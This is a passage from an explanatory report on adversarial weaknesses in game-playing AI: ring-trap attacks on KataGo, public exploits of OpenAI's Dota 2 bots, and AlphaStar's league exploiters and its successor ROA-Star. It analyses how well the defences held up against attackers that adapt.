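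The network was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, which suggests that having only 16 layers was not its main problem. If it had too few layers to analyse a large ring, it should do much better on small boards, where information has less far to travel. The researchers also built a ring position by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

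Convolution may still contribute to the vulnerability. The researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way as the transformers, and it became vulnerable to the original attacker at a lower level of playing strength than they did. ResTNet, a 2024 design that combines convolutional and transformer layers, handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still made mistakes.

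Both the transformer and the comparison network became easier for the original attacker to beat as they got better at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play the more likely cause, because it may discourage a program from exploring unfamiliar positions.

### What the defences achieved

The table compares the attacks. The last column gives the computation used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the computation used to train its victim.

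| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
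| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

On a pessimistic reading, every defence failed. A program that loses most of its games to a novice-level player is not secure, and nobody found a defence that covered all ring attacks, let alone other kinds. The researchers found the gift attack just by starting the attacker from a different point, so there may well be other weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

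A more optimistic reading is that the defences made attacks harder. The undefended KataGo lost 72% of its games to the original attacker at ten million visits, whereas the May 2024 network lost 56% to a newer attacker at only 65,536 visits. Blocking a known attack took few resources and worked well, which is valuable if most attackers will copy a published method. It also protects against people who can't query the program freely or run hundreds of GPU-days of training.

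The evidence that attacks came to need more computation is weaker than the evidence that they became less reliable. The attack on the May 2024 network took less than 1% of the computation used to train that network, excluding the computation for the earlier attacker it started from, since attackers can build on published work just as defenders can. The figure for the transformer was 467%, but that program had received very little training compared with KataGo, so the figure is not a sign of resistance. Fine-tuning the attacker, by itself, took less computation than training the transformer.

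The pessimistic reading is the better guide when the opponent can adapt. Testing the May 2024 network against only the two attacks that Wu had added to its training would have given loss rates of 3% and 0%, but a new attacker won most of its games against the network at the same or higher levels of search.

### KataGo's resistance in 2026

In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying research problem "still unsolved", because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all such positions.

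His example is the rule of thumb that an eye is usually false, meaning that it won't keep a group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, however, two eyes that look false by this rule can keep the whole group alive. People find this confusing at first but usually understand it after a few examples, whereas a network seems to need many examples of each variation.

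The trap has far too many variations to cover by hand, differing in the size of the ring, the number of liberties, whether the groups share those liberties, the size of any eyes and the number of groups. Wu expects that some combination will still cause a failure even with a great deal of extra training data. This fits the experiments by Tseng and colleagues, in which each new attacker found another version of the same trap.

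KataGo's networks have changed since those experiments. KataGo's training site lists the first network in a larger and stronger series in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack that network because their modified copy of the program could not run it without further engineering. In April 2026, volunteers contributed an even larger network. The site lists it as the strongest network with a reliable rating and has begun using it to generate self-play games.

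KataGo also gained an optional feature in October 2025 that lets it remember a good move it finds while a user explores a variation, and consider that move when the user returns to an earlier position. This could help someone studying a known blind spot, but it is off by default and the user must lead the program to the right position. The release notes, KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), also announce experimental support for training transformers.

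KataGo has since released its own transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights but doesn't mention rings. The 2024 transformer's failure is a reason not to assume that the new one is immune, although the 2024 program was much weaker and had no ring positions added to its training.

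No one appears to have published results for a new attacker trained against any of these later networks. They may be considerably more resistant than the May 2024 version, since they are stronger and KataGo has had more time to learn from ring positions. But the earlier networks also looked safe until someone trained a new attacker against them, and the later ones could prove vulnerable too, despite their higher ratings against other versions of KataGo.

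## OpenAI's Dota 2 bots against the public

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses by training attackers, while OpenAI looked for weaknesses in its bots for the video game Dota 2 by letting the public play against them. It did this in 2017 with a bot that played one-on-one, and in 2019 with OpenAI Five, which played the standard five-on-five game.

In Dota 2, two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a structure in the enemy base. Three lanes, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases. Each side has a steady stream of creeps, weak computer-controlled units that walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Players earn gold from creeps and spend it on items that strengthen their heroes. A team sees only the area around its own units and buildings.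 A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for a bot that acts on every fourth frame (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

### The one-against-one bot of 2017

Some Dota 2 tournaments include a one-against-one contest in which two heroes fight over a single lane. A player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying its first tower. OpenAI trained a bot for this contest by self-play and took it to The International, the game's main annual tournament, in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot beat the top player Arteezy 10–0, the one-against-one specialist Sumail 6–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0, and Sumail called it unbeatable.

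OpenAI then set up about 50 computers at the tournament and invited visitors to beat the bot by any means possible. They played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit:

- Creep pulling: the player gets the bot's creeps to chase them just as the creeps appear, and repeats this until dozens are following them around the map. The bot's tower eventually falls to attrition.
- An early speed advantage: the player buys two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which make their hero much faster than the bot's. This allows a quick first kill, and the player then has to use the head start to get a second.
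- An early burst of spells: the player kills the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five "razes" in quick succession. A raze hits a spot at a fixed distance from the hero, so this takes good aim.

Not every odd idea worked. One player tried and failed to distract the bot by rushing it with a courier, the unit that delivers items.

The professionals had missed these tricks partly because they were not looking for them. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017) that professionals mainly wanted to use the bot to improve their own play. Their defeats showed how strong the bot was in a normal contest. The visitors had a different goal, and there were many more of them.

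### Which of these were adversarial?

Creep pulling is the best candidate for a non-strategic exploit under the three-player test. It takes little fighting skill, and a competent human who saw dozens of creeps trailing an opponent would probably defend the tower or attack the opponent, who is earning very little gold. A player relying on creep pulling would then lose to an ordinary player whom the bot could beat easily.

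The burst of spells fails the test because it requires playing well. OpenAI reports that several players rated 6,000 to 7,000 beat the bot this way, on a scale where 58% of players are below 3,000. Anyone who can land those spells so reliably in the opening seconds of the game would kill most human opponents too.

The speed advantage is harder to classify. Spending everything on an early attack is a normal gamble in strategy games, and a human might also die to it. But the bot had trained with only a few dozen item combinations, which OpenAI had chosen in advance. If this combination wasn't among them, the bot had never had to learn the counter that a human would work out after one or two deaths. OpenAI thought it could fix all three exploits in much the same way it had fixed an earlier problem with items, which suggests that gaps in training were at least part of the cause.

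These classifications are tentative, since nobody recorded how the same visitors did with the same tricks against ordinary human opponents.

### Pajkatt's magic wand

The professional player Pajkatt exposed the earlier problem on the Monday of the tournament, when he beat the bot after losing to it twice. He had bought a magic wand unusually early. A wand collects charges as nearby enemies cast spells, and its owner can spend them to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight it seemed certain to win, then used the charges to heal.

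The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Y Combinator that it had never practised with or against a wand bought early in the game, so it had not learned what a wand with many charges could do. He thought Pajkatt had noticed this weakness and deliberately exploited it.

Pajkatt's use of the wand was closer to an exploit than to a better plan, because an experienced human would have known what a wand does and allowed for it. But it was not an adversarial policy in the full sense, because Pajkatt was also good enough to beat nearly any human.

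To fix this, OpenAI only had to add the early wand to the items that the bot might buy in its practice games. In self-play, the bot sometimes used the wand and sometimes faced it, so it learned the wand's effects from both sides. By Thursday, Sumail noticed that the bot was casting razes from where its opponent couldn't see it. This prevents the opponent's wand from gaining a charge, a rule that OpenAI's staff had not known about.

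Two days after Pajkatt's win, the latest bot had learned through self-play to bait opponents by taking needless damage from the first wave of creeps. This worked against the other versions it met in training but was a poor strategy against a very strong player. OpenAI's semi-professional tester thought the bot was broken, went in for an easy kill and lost. He lost five times before he learned to take advantage of the baiting. With only three hours before Arteezy arrived, OpenAI had Monday's bot play the first wave and the new one play the rest of the game. Further self-play removed the baiting, because copies of the bot learned not to fall for it.

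Self-play could correct the baiting because every copy of the bot kept running into it. No copy ever bought a wand early, so self-play could not have corrected that problem, and someone outside the training process had to point it out. OpenAI sometimes reduced this dependence on outsiders by making practice games more varied. OpenAI (2018) recalls that one tester consistently beat the one-against-one bot until the team varied the units' health, speed and other properties more widely in training, after which the tester began to lose.

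### OpenAI Five's matches

OpenAI Five controlled a whole team through five copies of the same neural network. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not forget how to handle earlier strategies. OpenAI also randomised the heroes, their items and their starting strength during training. Hand-written scripts, rather than the network, chose what the heroes bought.

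In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a team of former professionals and other top players. For a third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the bots' heroes. The audience deliberately picked a bad combination, and OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began. OpenAI (2018) reports that the estimate rose to 17% at one point, but the humans won in just under 36 minutes. The audience's choice was adversarial, but the loss is not evidence of a blind spot, because a bad line-up would also hurt a human team and OpenAI Five had correctly forecast that it would probably lose.

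Later that month the bots lost two games at The International, one to the professional team paiN Gaming and one to a group of Chinese stars. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, and paiN's strategic pushes then overcame them. The news site The Wire observed that the bots' heroes seemed reluctant to split up, although the map takes a long time to cross. The bots lost both games to stronger players using sound strategy, but their reluctance to split up mattered in 2019.

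OpenAI responded mainly by training for longer. By April 2019 OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, and on 13 April it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It was the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport.

OG's captain, N0tail, doubted that the bots were unbeatable. Machine learning blogger Alex Irpan quotes him as saying that OG would surely win one game in five, and would win "very very reliably" after 50 games. Irpan expected the public to find a "cheese" strategy, players' slang for a trick that works only on an unprepared opponent.

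### The Arena

Five days after the match, OpenAI opened the Arena, where anyone could sign up to play against OpenAI Five. It ran from the evening of 18 April to midnight on 21 April. According to OpenAI (2019), its purpose was to learn how far people could exploit the system or otherwise beat it reliably.

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 and losing 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some right after choosing their heroes poorly. Without those games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. Most of the teams that left were presumably losing, so the higher figure probably better reflects the bots' strength against the public.

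The first human win came after 459 games, more than six hours into the event. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the 115 players who beat the bots had an average rating of 6,500, and most were in the game's top rank. Even the teams that won at least once won only 24% of their games.

In judging how exploitable the bots were, however, the best team's results matter more than the average. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of them. The other 28 teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once.

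The same team won its ten games in a row. With a 1% chance in each game, ten straight wins would be essentially impossible. Even with a 74% chance, a team would manage that only about once in 20 attempts. Because people noticed the run only after it happened, and the team may have played many other games, 74% is not a firm lower limit on its win rate. But the run is strong evidence that the team had found something that the other 3,192 teams had not.

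### How one team won ten in a row

According to the best available account, from the gaming news site ONE Esports, the team consistently split up to attack along separate lanes, a tactic called split-pushing, and avoided large fights, where OpenAI Five was most dangerous. The team also killed the bots' creeps before they reached its base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the bots could not easily break in.

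The players used invisibility to escape ambushes and to make hit-and-run attacks on buildings. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. When the bots' Ancient lost its protection, the players destroyed it quickly because OpenAI Five was slow to come back and defend it.

Part of this is ordinary strategy. In a discussion that the writer gwern started about the OG match, one player called split-pushing the typical answer to a team that moves as a group and attacks one objective after another. It works against human teams too, because a group can't be in three places at once.

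The handling of invisibility and the late defence of the Ancient look more like errors specific to the bots. Experienced players buy items that reveal invisible heroes, and they know when to abandon an attack and protect their base. A competent human team would probably have done both, making the method much less reliable. The winning method was therefore part counter-strategy and part exploit. The three-player test doesn't show how much each contributed, because there is no record of the team using the same plan against good human opponents. The players were skilled, however, unlike KataGo's attacker.

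Self-play may explain the weakness. Berner and colleagues report that early in training, the bots tended to gather in one lane and fight whoever came. OpenAI discouraged this by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving, although a later experiment suggested this made little difference. The finished bots moved around the map much more but still relied heavily on group fights. Because they trained only against versions of themselves, they may seldom have met a team that refused to fight and kept attacking elsewhere.

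The bots' scripted behavior was a separate problem. During the Arena, team member nadipity hosted a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where the developers said that the bots did not choose when to buy consumable items, including wards. They also admitted that the bots were bad at placing wards, which players put on the map to see more of it. Brockman wrote on Twitter that the scripted parts were a clear weakness that more training would not change, but that the bots could learn many other things, including how to deal with invisibility.

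The bots could not adapt during the event because OpenAI had exported a frozen policy a few days earlier and did not update it with results from the Arena games. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that teams therefore repeated whatever had worked. A human team that lost to split-pushing three times would start to expect it, but OpenAI Five remained just as vulnerable however many times it lost.

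Learning from these games would not have helped the bots much either. One developer explained that a few thousand human games would have little effect among the millions that the bots played against each other. To fix the weakness, OpenAI would have had to identify the situation missing from training and make it common there, as it did after Pajkatt's win.

### How much the Arena could show

Brockman concluded that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". He said this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert.

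The first statement is well supported. Players shared weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, and an easy trick would have spread quickly and produced far more than 42 wins. The visitors in 2017 played about 1,000 games and found several ways to win, so OpenAI Five was evidently much harder to exploit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because five people have to coordinate to test an idea against OpenAI Five, and a full game takes much longer.

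The Arena results are not enough to support the broader conclusion about robustness. The event lasted 78 hours, and the ten-game streak shows that skilled players could find a dependable method in that time. With a few more weeks, they might have refined it or taught it to others. Teams also gave up on more than two-fifths of the games that OpenAI Five won. Its 2018 defeats and the winning method of 2019 both involved weaknesses that mattered late in the game, so teams that quit early could not test them.

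The players also had to use a reduced version of Dota 2. Only 17 of the game's 117 heroes were available, and OpenAI had removed items that let a player control several units at once. The player who recommended split-pushing in gwern's discussion complained that the heroes best suited to it were missing. OpenAI could reasonably defend these limits because the bots had not trained for the full game, but the limits narrowed the public's search and may have excluded the most natural way to exploit the bots' preference for fighting as a group.

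Human players can also explore only a tiny part of a game this large. At 45 minutes each, all the competitive games in the Arena would add up to about seven and a half months of play. An attacker trained with 1% as much experience as OpenAI Five would have had 450 years of play. People make better use of each game because they can form a theory about a weakness and test it, but years of human play against KataGo had not exposed the ring trap that a trained attacker found.

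No one reported training such an attacker against OpenAI Five. The nearest thing was Rerun, a new version of the bot that OpenAI trained from scratch after the Arena to test its methods. Trained with about 20% of the computation used for the original, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If the two swapped sides, this means OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5. But Rerun learned by self-play and was a better Dota player, so its wins do not reveal a particular flaw in OpenAI Five.

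An attacker trained only to beat OpenAI Five might have needed much less computation than Rerun, and might have found a trick that a weak human team could copy. It might also have failed, as some attackers did against the simulated robots. OpenAI turned OpenAI Five off on 22 April 2019, the day after the Arena closed, without training such an attacker.

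## AlphaStar and the players who found its weaknesses

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained alongside attackers that learned to find its weaknesses, a defence that OpenAI's bots lacked. It was eventually rated above almost every human player, but some people still found situations it handled badly.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. Players see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions.

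### MaNa's live game

In December 2018, AlphaStar won five test games against the professional player TLO and five against his teammate MaNa. TLO was at a disadvantage because he had to play Protoss instead of Zerg, his usual race. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced these results, describes MaNa as one of the ten strongest Protoss players. MaNa played a new version of AlphaStar live on 24 January 2019.

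MaNa repeatedly sent a flying transport with a few soldiers to AlphaStar's base. When AlphaStar brought its army back to defend, the transport flew away, then returned once the army had left. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) reports that AlphaStar kept making this mistake and that responding to the raids slowed its economy. MaNa used the time to build a stronger army and won.

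Such raids are a normal part of StarCraft. A good human player might turn the whole army around once but would then leave a few units at home. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) points out that professionals don't win tournament matches by getting an opponent to repeat an obvious mistake. MaNa's win resembles Pajkatt's win over OpenAI's one-against-one bot. MaNa was a very strong player using a sound tactic, but it worked so well only because of an error that a competent human would have corrected.

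### Was it the camera, the training or an old flaw?

The new version had to move a camera around the map as a human does, whereas the agents that had beaten MaNa could observe everything visible to their side across the whole map at once. It had also trained for only seven days, about half as long as those agents.

Korzekwa suspects that these two differences mattered most. The new version seemed less willing to split its army and less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map, possibly because it had to remember whatever was off screen. An extra week of training also made a large difference. The agents that had played TLO, which had trained for about as long as the new version, lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa.

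DeepMind's internal ratings are some evidence against the camera explanation, since an agent with the camera rated almost as high as one without it. But these ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents. If none of those agents used repeated raids, the ratings could not reflect how well an agent defended against such raids.

AlphaStar also reacted to the transport each time, so detecting it was not the main problem. The camera may have made it harder to control two groups of units at once, but that doesn't fully explain why AlphaStar kept making the same choice. More training would have helped only if it included opponents that exploited this choice, so the December agents quite plausibly had the same flaw. The best test would have been to repeat the raids against them.

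Their perfect record is weak evidence that they had no such flaw. MaNa faced a different agent in each game, so he could not find a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, told the audience that DeepMind had picked the five agents as the least exploitable set in its training league.

The December agents also controlled their units with superhuman speed and precision. Korzekwa measured five-second bursts during battles and found that AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions per minute or more in each of its wins against MaNa. He found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. DeepMind credited the wins to better decisions, and noted that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute against MaNa's 390. However, MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new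 orders. If an agent wins most of its battles through precise control, its other weaknesses may rarely affect the result.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, much as repeated retraining did in matching pennies. A later DeepMind post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again.

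Fictitious play avoids this problem by training against the whole history of play. In each round, the learner finds a best response to the average of all earlier policies:

$$\pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, u(\pi, \bar{\pi}_t), \qquad \bar{\pi}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\pi_k$$

Here $\bar{\pi}_t$ is a mixture that picks one of the first $t$ policies at random before each game. If the first policy in rock-paper-scissors is rock, the next is paper. Paper remains the best response until the history contains more than twice as much paper as rock, and then scissors becomes the best response. The best response keeps changing, but each run lasts longer, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors gradually approach one third. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, so its exploitability falls to zero.

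This guarantee is hard to obtain in practice because it requires a true best response in every round. Reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response and may miss a whole class of tactics. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main paper on AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries a few flying units, it uses them badly and loses more often, so training steers it away from them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build flying units and use them well.

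The mixture may have no defence against a tactic that no policy in the history uses. The ring trap in Go and the early magic wand in Dota 2 were tactics of this kind. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture, and developers usually release the latest policy instead. DeepMind drew the December agents from a mixture, but its final version of AlphaStar used a single network for each race.

AlphaStar's developers reduced the exploration problem by starting from human games. Their agents first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, and later training penalised them for moving too far from this human style. In a simplified experiment, an agent trained without human data had a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the standard version.

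### Attackers inside the league

DeepMind called its training system a league because the agents played against a growing collection of frozen copies of one another. It had three kinds of learning agent:

- Main agents tried to beat everyone. There was one for each race, and these were the agents that DeepMind eventually tested against the public.
- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
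- League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

The exploiters were essentially attackers trained by victim-play, except that the victims also kept learning. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a frozen copy of it for the main agents to practise against. The league then reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human play, and trained it to find another weakness. An exploiter that was winning less than 20% of its games could first practise against older versions of the main agents, much as KataGo's attackers worked up through older networks.

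Main agents didn't choose their past opponents evenly. With an even choice, an agent would waste many games on opponents it always beat, and a rare but effective exploit would hardly affect its training. The league instead selected opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with probability proportional to

$$\left(1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)\right)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the agent beats 30% of the time appears 49 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. The rule pushes the agent to do well against its worst opponent, which is closer to reducing exploitability than maximising its average win rate would be.

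Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in smaller experiments with one race and one map. The table shows each agent's rating against a fixed set of test agents, and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
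| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by plain self-play earned nearly the best rating, but they often lost the ability to beat at least one earlier version of themselves. A developer looking only at the ratings would see almost no difference between plain self-play and the top-rated method.

The exploiters brought a larger improvement. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The researchers also compared whole populations, using the mixture of agents from each that was hardest to exploit. This score rose from 6% without exploiters to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds.

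These gains were measured against other agents from the same training system. The test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full league, so agents that had trained with league exploiters may have had an advantage. The experiments support the use of exploiters, but they don't show how the agents would do against an attacker using a tactic that never appeared in the league.

The exploiters were often narrow specialists that could beat a strong agent and still lose to a weaker one. The main agents mostly formed a consistent order, with newer ones beating older ones. Counting only win rates of at least 70%, Vinyals and colleagues found around 3,000,000 three-player loops that included an exploiter in the full league, but only about 200 among the main agents alone.

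As training went on, the main exploiters performed worse, and the main agents did better against 17 strategies held out of training. Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. The results against the held-out strategies are better evidence, because the exploiters, like the attacker that failed against a well-trained chess program, may have become unable to find weaknesses that were still there.

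### Do loops disappear at the top?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed that loops become rarer as players get stronger. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in loops. The shape is narrow at the upper end because the best players have few exploitable differences in style, and narrow at the lower end because there are few ways to lose to everyone. Wang and colleagues relied on this idea in their three-player test.

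The wide middle is easy to prove. Early in a game of Go, each player can send a coded message through the order in which they place stones on their own half of the board. The 180 points there allow about $180!$ orders, or roughly 1,000 bits of information. Each player then knows the other's strategy and plays on or resigns according to a table agreed in advance. Because the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, Go has a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible person would play this way, so the proof is weak evidence about ordinary games.

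To study more realistic play, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled agents in several games and measured the loops at each level of strength. They found the mixture of agents that none of the others could beat on average, removed its members, and repeated the process with the rest. The removed groups were largest at middling strength and small near the top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found a similar pattern in human games of online chess, and *JiangJun* (2023) found one in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

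The Go evidence came only from games on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The agents were search programs with different search depths and random seeds. Some tried to lose, and none had trained to exploit another. The StarCraft evidence came from AlphaStar's league, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that it may reflect how AlphaStar trained more than the game itself.

KataGo's defeat is hard to fit into the simplest version of their model, in which strategies lie in layers and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The attacker beats KataGo, so it can't be in a lower layer than KataGo. If KataGo were in a higher layer than amateurs, the attacker would be too, and it would beat them. But it loses to amateurs, so all three would have to share a layer, even though KataGo is far stronger than an amateur in ordinary play.

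Czarnecki and colleagues don't claim that real games have such neat layers. They warn that reinforcement learning can produce strategies that beat the required opponents but are highly exploitable, and they mention the weaknesses people found in OpenAI Five. One could argue that KataGo was never near the top, since a perfect player would not fall for the ring trap. In that case, nobody can tell how high a program ranks without already knowing its worst opponent, so the model offers little reassurance about a new program.

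The Go results and the spinning top are compatible if loops involving strong players are rare among the players one would normally sample but easy for a dedicated attacker to create. That kind of rarity is no reason to trust a strong agent. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that stronger agents need fewer different training partners because there are fewer styles left to cover. But KataGo was extremely strong, and millions of practice games against itself did not expose the ring trap.

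### What the ladder measured

DeepMind tested the final AlphaStar on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online system, which matches players of similar strength. This version played all three races, saw the game through a camera view and had a stricter limit on its actions. Vinyals and colleagues report ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league, and above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

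AlphaStar played anonymously against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment but didn't know when they were facing it. DeepMind had to stop testing an earlier version because players had identified it, and used several accounts for the final version to make it harder to recognize. These precautions gave a fair estimate of AlphaStar's strength against unsuspecting opponents, but they also prevented people from studying it and returning with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues state that the conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

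The final version of AlphaStar played only 30 games with each race, or 90 in total. If one ladder player in a thousand knew a trick that beat it every time, there would be about a 91% chance that none of its 90 opponents knew the trick. In that case, the trick would not have lowered its rating. Once the trick became public, though, AlphaStar might lose most of its games.

Thousands of teams in OpenAI's Arena knew what they were facing and could try again, so it tested repeated play better than AlphaStar's ladder games did. The ladder games were a better test of ordinary strength because opponents played normally and the game had far fewer restrictions.

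### The mistakes that players saw

Ladder players began identifying AlphaStar afterwards from recordings of their games. One clue was that it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts skilled players rely on to select units. Korzekwa examined recordings of suspected AlphaStar games and described several mistakes that strong humans almost never make. The program trapped its own units inside its base with its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy, and stuck with tactics that were not working, as it had against MaNa.

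These games suggest that AlphaStar had weaknesses but don't show how exploitable the final version was. Players had inferred that they were facing AlphaStar, and DeepMind tested several versions that summer. The suspected accounts also won about 90% to 95% of their games early on, so their mistakes usually didn't lose them the match.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent report that in the games DeepMind published, Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. In a cannon rush, a player secretly builds armed towers near the opponent's base at the start of the game. The researchers blame poor scouting, which left AlphaStar unaware of what its opponent was doing.

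If so, the weakness did not arise simply because the tactic was missing from training. DeepMind's January post says that cannon rushes were popular early in the league that produced the December agents, before better strategies replaced them. Vinyals and colleagues also included the cannon rush among the strategies they used to test the final agents. An agent can apparently cope with the version of a tactic it meets in training and still lose to a human's version. But Huang and colleagues give no win rate for the rush, and a few losses to Grandmasters are very different from a 97% win rate by a novice.

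In DeepMind's October post, MaNa said he found the games compelling but that, as a professional, he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". He didn't say whether he could use them to win consistently.

Other results suggest that AlphaStar was not easy to beat. *Take That, Humans!* reports that visitors to the 2019 BlizzCon gaming convention queued to play it and lost heavily. AlphaStar also reportedly beat Serral, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. If an easy trick existed, Serral did not find it in those five games, and MaNa had not found one in his first five, but a short match leaves little time to test ideas.

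### ROA-Star and players who could try again

Huang and colleagues designed a training method, ROA-Star, to fix the problems they saw in AlphaStar. When they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. This supports the less comforting explanation for the exploiters' decline in DeepMind's league. Huang and colleagues think that an exploiter searching freely through all possible strategies becomes increasingly unlikely to find one that works against a strong opponent.

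ROA-Star assigns most exploiters a strategy from a set of 193 taken from human games. Some exploiters start from a copy of the main agent's network and practise the strategies that already work best for it, to find small errors in how it fights. Others practise strategies that the main agent carries out poorly and has probably explored too little. An exploiter keeps the same strategy until its next reset, which gives it time to learn the strategy properly.

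The method also trains a network to predict what the opponent has built out of sight, and rewards the agent for scouting that improves the prediction. In a five-day experiment, this raised the win rate against one specialised opponent from 22% to 52%, and against three others by 6 to 10 percentage points.

After ten days of training, Huang and colleagues played the main agents from both leagues against every agent that either league had produced. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star averaged 84.1% and won 44% of its games against its toughest opponent.

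At the reported speed, the rebuilt AlphaStar's ten days of training amounted to about 5% of the steps that DeepMind's main agent took, so the 1% figure is not an estimate for the AlphaStar that played on the ladder. ROA-Star's 44% is only an upper limit on its true worst case.

Huang and colleagues then ran a kind of human test that the ladder games had not included. After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professional Protoss players each played 20 games against it on one map. The researchers encouraged the players to look for weaknesses, let them study recordings between games, and gave them a week between the first ten games and the last ten.

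| Player | ROA-Star's wins | Player's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 12 | 8 |
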